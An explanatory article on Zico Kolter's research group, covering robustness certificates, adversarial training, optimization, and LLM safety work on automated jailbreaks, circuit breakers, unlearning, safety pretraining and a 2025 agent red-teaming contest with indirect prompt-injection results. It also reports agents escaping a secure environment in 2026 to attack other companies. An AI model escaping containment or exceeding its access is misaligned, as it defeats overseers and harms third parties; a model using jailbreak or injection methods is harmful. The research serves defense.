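The best earlier result from any method at a radius of 0.5 was 57%, so the gain was 14 points. The lead had disappeared by a radius of 2, and the best specially trained method reached 23.4% at a radius of 3. The certificate was the same as in 2019. The improvement came from larger models trained on more data, which suggests that certified accuracy can rise as general image models get better. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined diffusion with specially trained networks and raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 36% to 53%.

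The method was still under development in 2025. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images used to train classifiers, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests the approach on other vision tasks. Going into 2026, the method still reduced accuracy, though by less than in 2019. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of photographs correctly on its own, compared with 82.8% inside their defense at the lowest noise level and 60% at the highest.

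A certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen distance. This is the other main limitation, and better noise removal cannot fix it. In March 2019 the LocusLab blog called the group's convex defenses "unbreakable", which is true only for those small changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, and other researchers had fooled classifiers this way. Another team had defeated face recognition with specially made glasses. Wong and Kolter raised both cases in their first paper, and in 2020 the group proposed learning sets of realistic changes from data. Attacks on language models change words, so pixel distances don't apply to them either.

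### Training on attacks

The most successful defense without a proof was adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Each step of a PGD attack adds a gradient calculation, so training with PGD can take many times longer than usual. A much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a single step. Researchers had dismissed FGSM as useless for training, with good reason. A CIFAR-10 network trained on it in the standard way got 0% of images right when attacked with PGD.

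In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter found that FGSM training works if each attack starts from a random point within the limit. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, the random start raised accuracy under PGD attack from 0% to 44%. A slightly longer step raised it to 46%, compared with the 45.8% reported for the original PGD training. Too long a step brought accuracy back to 0%. They named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting, and it may explain why earlier attempts had not worked.

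Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45% in six minutes, compared with ten hours for the fastest earlier method. Most of that gap came from general techniques for fast training, such as a better schedule of step sizes. With the same techniques, PGD training needed 17 minutes, so the faster attack itself made training about three times faster. Given 69 minutes, PGD reached 50.7%, so the stronger attack was still worth using when there was time for it. On ImageNet, the faster method reached 43% against changes of up to 2 brightness levels in 12 hours, compared with about 50 hours before.

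A month later, the same three researchers reported in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) that much of the field had been training for too long. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least do not get much worse, even after they fit the training images perfectly. The researchers found that adversarially trained networks can get much worse as training continues. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

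Standard PGD training with early stopping did just as well as TRADES, a newer method, and nearly all the other improvements published in the previous several years. TRADES had reported an error of 43.4%, apparently far better than standard training, but that figure depended on stopping early. When Rice, Wong and Kolter trained it to the end, its error was 50.6%. They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images. None clearly beat early stopping, although extra unlabeled data sometimes did at particular points in training.

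### The edge of stability

Cohen then studied a more basic question, why ordinary training works at all. Gradient descent moves the weights downhill by the slope times a step size η. On a bowl-shaped error ½ax², where a is the curvature, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.01 and a = 150, the factor is −0.5, so x jumps from side to side but gets closer to the minimum. With a = 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than a hundred times further away than it started. In general, x moves away from the minimum when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

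The sharpness of a network's error is its largest curvature in any direction. Standard theory assumes that it stays below 2/η, where η is the step size. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that it usually doesn't. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose steadily to 2/η, or 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, as the theory predicts. About 215 steps later the error spiked, but it then kept falling, with many small rises, while the sharpness hovered around 200.

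The same pattern appeared across many networks and tasks. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size η partway through training, the sharpness immediately started rising toward the new, higher value of 2/η. Using steps small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η was possible but slow, and in one case training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. Other researchers had observed parts of this behavior, and Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured much of it. The sharpness settles at 2/η when each step uses every training example. Practical training uses small random batches, and the sharpness does not settle there, although the step size still affects it strongly.

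Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the weights do not diverge. Their explanation can be illustrated by a valley with error ½S(y)x², where x is the distance from the floor, y is the position along it, and S is the sharpness, which varies with y. The slope in the y direction is ½S′(y)x², which is the same on both walls because x is squared. Bouncing between the walls therefore pushes the weights toward flatter parts of the valley, and wider bounces push them harder. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the bounces shrink.

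Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this to predict the course of training. They averaged out the bouncing and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains, which they called a central flow. The error falls steadily along this path, and the bouncing adds the visible rises. Their derivation is informal, but the equations closely predicted long stretches of training for several kinds of network. They also found that RMSProp, a popular method that adjusts its own step sizes, moves toward flatter regions where it can take larger steps. How to extend the equations to random batches and why the sharpness rises remained open problems. Theorists were still working on the subject in June 2026, when *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* appeared.

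Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Kolter challenged another standard theory, uniform convergence, which is meant to explain why networks do well on new data by bounding the gap between training and test error for a whole class of networks at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), they showed that such bounds can get worse with more training data while the real error improves, and constructed cases where even the tightest possible bound gives almost no information about that error.

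### Bosch and the researchers' later careers

Bosch, the German engineering company, paid for much of this work. In June 2018 it opened an AI lab in Pittsburgh and committed $8 million to research across CMU, according to CMU's *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018). TribLive's *Bosch launches AI center at CMU, invests $8M in university research* reported that the money would be spread over five years and that Bosch had hired Kolter as its chief AI scientist. In a biography from his time as an assistant professor, Kolter wrote that the company's AI center funded much of his group's research. Bosch's support included a grant for Cohen, and two Bosch researchers in Germany co-wrote the 2018 paper on larger provable networks. The US defense research agency DARPA, not Bosch, sponsored the first convex defense.

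Wong was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, then joined the faculty of the University of Pennsylvania. Nagarajan became a research scientist at Google. Rice was still at CMU in 2022, during the work with diffusion models. Cohen joined the Flatiron Institute, a research center in New York, and continued to work with Kolter on central flows.

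## Safety of large language models and Kolter's outside roles, from 2023

Kolter returned to adversarial examples because of chatbots. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway. Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to find them automatically had little success. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a computer could find them reliably. Using small open models, whose weights anyone can download, they searched for text that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. One of these models, Vicuna, produced harmful output for 99 of 100 test requests.

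More surprisingly, text found using open models also jailbroke commercial chatbots, even though the researchers could not see inside them. In 2023, the highest success rates were 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. These rates may not apply to current models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which Zou and colleagues suspected was why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models.

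The lab wrote the paper with outside collaborators. Andy Zou and Matt Fredrikson were at CMU, and Zou was also affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Zifan Wang worked. Two other co-authors were at Google DeepMind. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

Zou and colleagues doubted that developers could fix the problem by patching finished models. After a decade of research, image classifiers were still vulnerable, and hardly anyone used the best defenses, including the lab's own randomized smoothing, because of their drawbacks. They suggested looking for alternatives to repairing models that can already produce harmful content. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said he had thought he was finished with the subject but had been drawn back to it.

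### Interrupting harmful output

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) proposed an alternative defense that changes what happens inside the model as it starts to produce something harmful. Zou, Phan and colleagues developed it at Gray Swan AI, a security company that Kolter and Fredrikson co-founded. Kolter took part as an adviser to the company, so this is better described as Gray Swan's work than the lab's.

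At each layer, a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The method trains a modified copy of the model on two sets of examples. For harmful text, training makes the copy's representation as unrelated as possible to the original's. For harmless text, it keeps the two close together. The quantity to minimize is

c₁ · max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c₂ · ‖s − s′‖

where r and r′ are the original and new representations of a harmful example, and s and s′ are those of a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If r is (3, 4), for instance, an unchanged r′ gives a cosine of 1. Changing r′ to (4, −3) gives 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The max stops training from pushing the cosine below zero. At first all the weight is on disrupting harmful representations. By the end of training, c₁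 has halved and c₂ has risen from zero to match it.

This defense is meant to work against any attack. A jailbreak can be phrased in endless ways, but if they all lead to similar harmful output, they probably also lead to similar representations just before it. A defense that disrupts those representations would not need to recognize the input.

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models with nine kinds of attack and with plain harmful requests. For Mistral, they also tested a version adversarially trained against the 2023 attack. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary conversation on a scale up to 10.

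| Model and training | Average attack success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

The 2023 attack succeeded 7.8% of the time against the adversarially trained Mistral, compared with 11.2% against the circuit breakers, but another attack succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% against the circuit breakers. Training on one attack gave uneven protection, as it had with image classifiers, and made the model noticeably worse at conversation.

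The following month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) presented evidence that the robustness claims were too optimistic when attackers have access to a model's internals. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* gives a more favorable view, based on a late-2024 contest in which participants tried to jailbreak 25 models. Gray Swan ran the contest, and a Gray Swan co-founder co-wrote the article.

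### Forgetting, and never learning

A jailbreak cannot extract dangerous information that a model does not know. Unlearning methods try to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. To test these methods, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors for *TOFU* and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on these pairs, then use an unlearning method to make it forget some authors while remembering the rest. Because the authors are fictional, the model's earlier training data cannot have included them, so researchers can compare the model with one that never learned the material.

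None of the existing methods tested made a model behave as if it had never seen the authors it was meant to forget. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the benchmark the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

By then the group had begun to doubt how people tested unlearning. In 2025 Zhili Feng, Avi Schwarzschild and Kolter, who had all worked on TOFU, joined CMU colleagues and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to examine the standard evaluations. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests give the model so much new information that they may teach it the forgotten material again. Suppose a model has forgotten an author's biography, and a tester trains it on half of that biography to see whether it can recall the rest. A correct answer could mean that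 the model had kept the memory, or that the training gave it enough clues to work out the answer.

Many tests also relied on accidental correlations. Feng and colleagues concluded that current evaluations can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. They proposed that tests should add as little information as possible and account for the task they use to look for the lost knowledge.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the need for unlearning. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests after this stage, but the CMU group made several changes to the pretraining data itself.

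They first had a GPT-4 model score 10,000 web texts for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on the scores. A larger language model also scored each text, and they kept the higher of the two scores so that they would miss fewer harmful texts. With these tools they filtered 600 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

The researchers had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text with explanations, because deleting it would leave gaps in a model's knowledge, especially of history. This produced about 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned texts with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker declines a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles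 with a moral lesson.

Finally, they inserted a special tag into harmful passages during pretraining so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harmful content. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure favors continuations that make the tag less likely to come next. Earlier researchers had added such tags after pretraining, but Maini and colleagues found that an association learned this way broke down after further training, even on harmless data.

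The full set of changes cut the rate of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering scores on standard tests of ability, though their model also refused some harmless requests. It had 1.7 billion weights, which was small even in 2025, so the result does not show how well the approach would work on the largest models.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a separate project, also found that adding synthetic text to pretraining improved a model's later behavior. The method had a marginal effect on general ability and did not clearly require filtering the rest of the data. That would make it easier to adopt, since developers could add the text to their existing training mix without new algorithms.

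*Safety Pretraining* relied partly on the claim that it is difficult or impossible to make models unlearn harmful material. Less than two months later, Feng and colleagues weakened that claim by showing that the tests behind such conclusions could be misleading. Kolter and Alex Robey co-authored both papers. However, neither the attack results nor the practical case for avoiding a cleanup whose success is hard to check depends on that claim.

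### The people and their other projects

Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and Dylan Sam shared first authorship of *Safety Pretraining*. By then Maini and Robey were also at DatologyAI, a company that works on training data, and Zou had a second affiliation with Gray Swan. The other CMU authors were Yash Savani, Yiding Jiang, Zachary Lipton and Kolter. Yixuan Even Xu, Feng and Schwarzschild were also at CMU for the 2025 work on unlearning. Shared authorship shows who was working with Kolter, but it does not establish who belonged to his lab or whom he formally advised. Lipton, for example, was a professor with his own group.

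The lab's work is also hard to separate from Gray Swan's. The company's list of its research, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, includes a 2025 test for detecting deceptive reasoning in language models, by Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others.

The group also continued to work on subjects other than safety. In 2025 its projects included generating an image in a single step and playing Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. On his website, Kolter still lists implicit models, which include deep equilibrium models, among his research subjects.

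### A public contest to attack AI agents

By 2025 developers were giving language models access to email, files and payment systems. These models, called agents, can take harmful actions as well as produce harmful text. They also read material from strangers, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent may open. This is called an indirect attack, to distinguish it from a direct attack by the person talking to the agent.

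From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute led a public red-teaming contest, in which people attack systems with their owners' consent to find weaknesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it, so developers that had received advance notice of the 2023 attack were now helping to pay people to find new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, published that July, describes the contest and its results.

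Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, without knowing which model they faced. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. An AI system judged each attempt first, and experts from the UK and US government AI institutes decided appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also gives success rates per session, which are higher:

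| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopting a conflicting goal | 7.0% | not tested |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Even a low success rate is a problem when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In the contest, every model eventually failed at every type of task the organizers set.

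The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke the rules in nearly all the situations within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly safer and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

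The results also showed that attacks that beat the more robust models usually transferred to weaker ones, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. This fits the 2023 suspicion that similar training produces similar vulnerabilities, although the 2025 attacks came from people instead of an automated search. The models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

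### Oversight of OpenAI

In August 2024, two months after becoming head of CMU's Machine Learning Department, Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) cited his team's work on bypassing the safeguards of language models and said he was chief technical adviser at Gray Swan and chief expert at Bosch. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which then included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

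The committee had started earlier that year as an advisory group, which OpenAI said would make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with Kolter as chair, and Altman left the committee. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gives the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. Company leaders must brief the committee on the safety tests for major models.

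These powers became part of a legal settlement in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change on several conditions, including that safety decisions come before financial ones. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the new company, and the committee is part of the Foundation's board. Kolter sits on that board but not on the company's, although he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the safety information it receives.

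Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. He told the Associated Press that it could request delays until the company had taken particular precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has criticized OpenAI, thought Kolter had a suitable background and was "cautiously optimistic". He also warned that the commitments might turn out to be only words on paper. Outsiders have little means of finding out whether they are, because the committee's decisions are secret.

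The committee's work soon involved more than releases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working in a supposedly secure internal environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies' systems. Delaying a release cannot prevent an incident like this, because the model is already running inside the company. The committee also oversees the safety of model development, but its authority there is less specific than its power over releases.

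In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to Kolter's committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on testing AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but said the committee's other members took the problem seriously. He also urged outsiders to judge AI companies by verifiable behavior and results.

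### Overlapping interests

Kolter thus helps oversee OpenAI while having a stake in the outside testing of AI models, as an academic and as a company founder. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* listed him as co-founder and chief scientist, and Fredrikson as chief executive. The company sells security testing to AI developers and other businesses. On its website, Gray Swan calls itself the leading evaluator of advanced models before their release and lists OpenAI among the organizations that trust it.

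Kolter's roles at OpenAI and Gray Swan create a potential conflict of interest. If OpenAI uses Gray Swan's tests to support a release, Kolter's committee may have to judge evidence from his own company. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Some of the lab's research raises a related concern because it compares OpenAI's models with those of competitors or looks for weaknesses in them. Kolter also has outside funding, including a 2025 grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences for AI safety research, but this does not remove his interest in the two companies.

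Kolter's experience is also a good argument for having someone like him in the role. A committee that relies on company briefings needs members who can recognize a weak safety test, and few people have as much experience breaking defenses. When he joined the board, he told a reporter, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing" (The Bradford Era, *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety*, 2024).

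The 2025 contest is some evidence that these ties did not suppress unwelcome results. OpenAI was a sponsor and Kolter was already on its board, but the published results showed that OpenAI's models failed repeatedly and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. Participants did not know which models they were attacking, and government experts settled disputed cases. These safeguards make the contest more credible, but they do not apply to the committee's confidential work.

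Recusal could reduce that conflict of interest. The Foundation announced that Christiano, who kept his government post, would recuse himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment in 2024, it disclosed his position at Gray Swan but did not mention a similar recusal.
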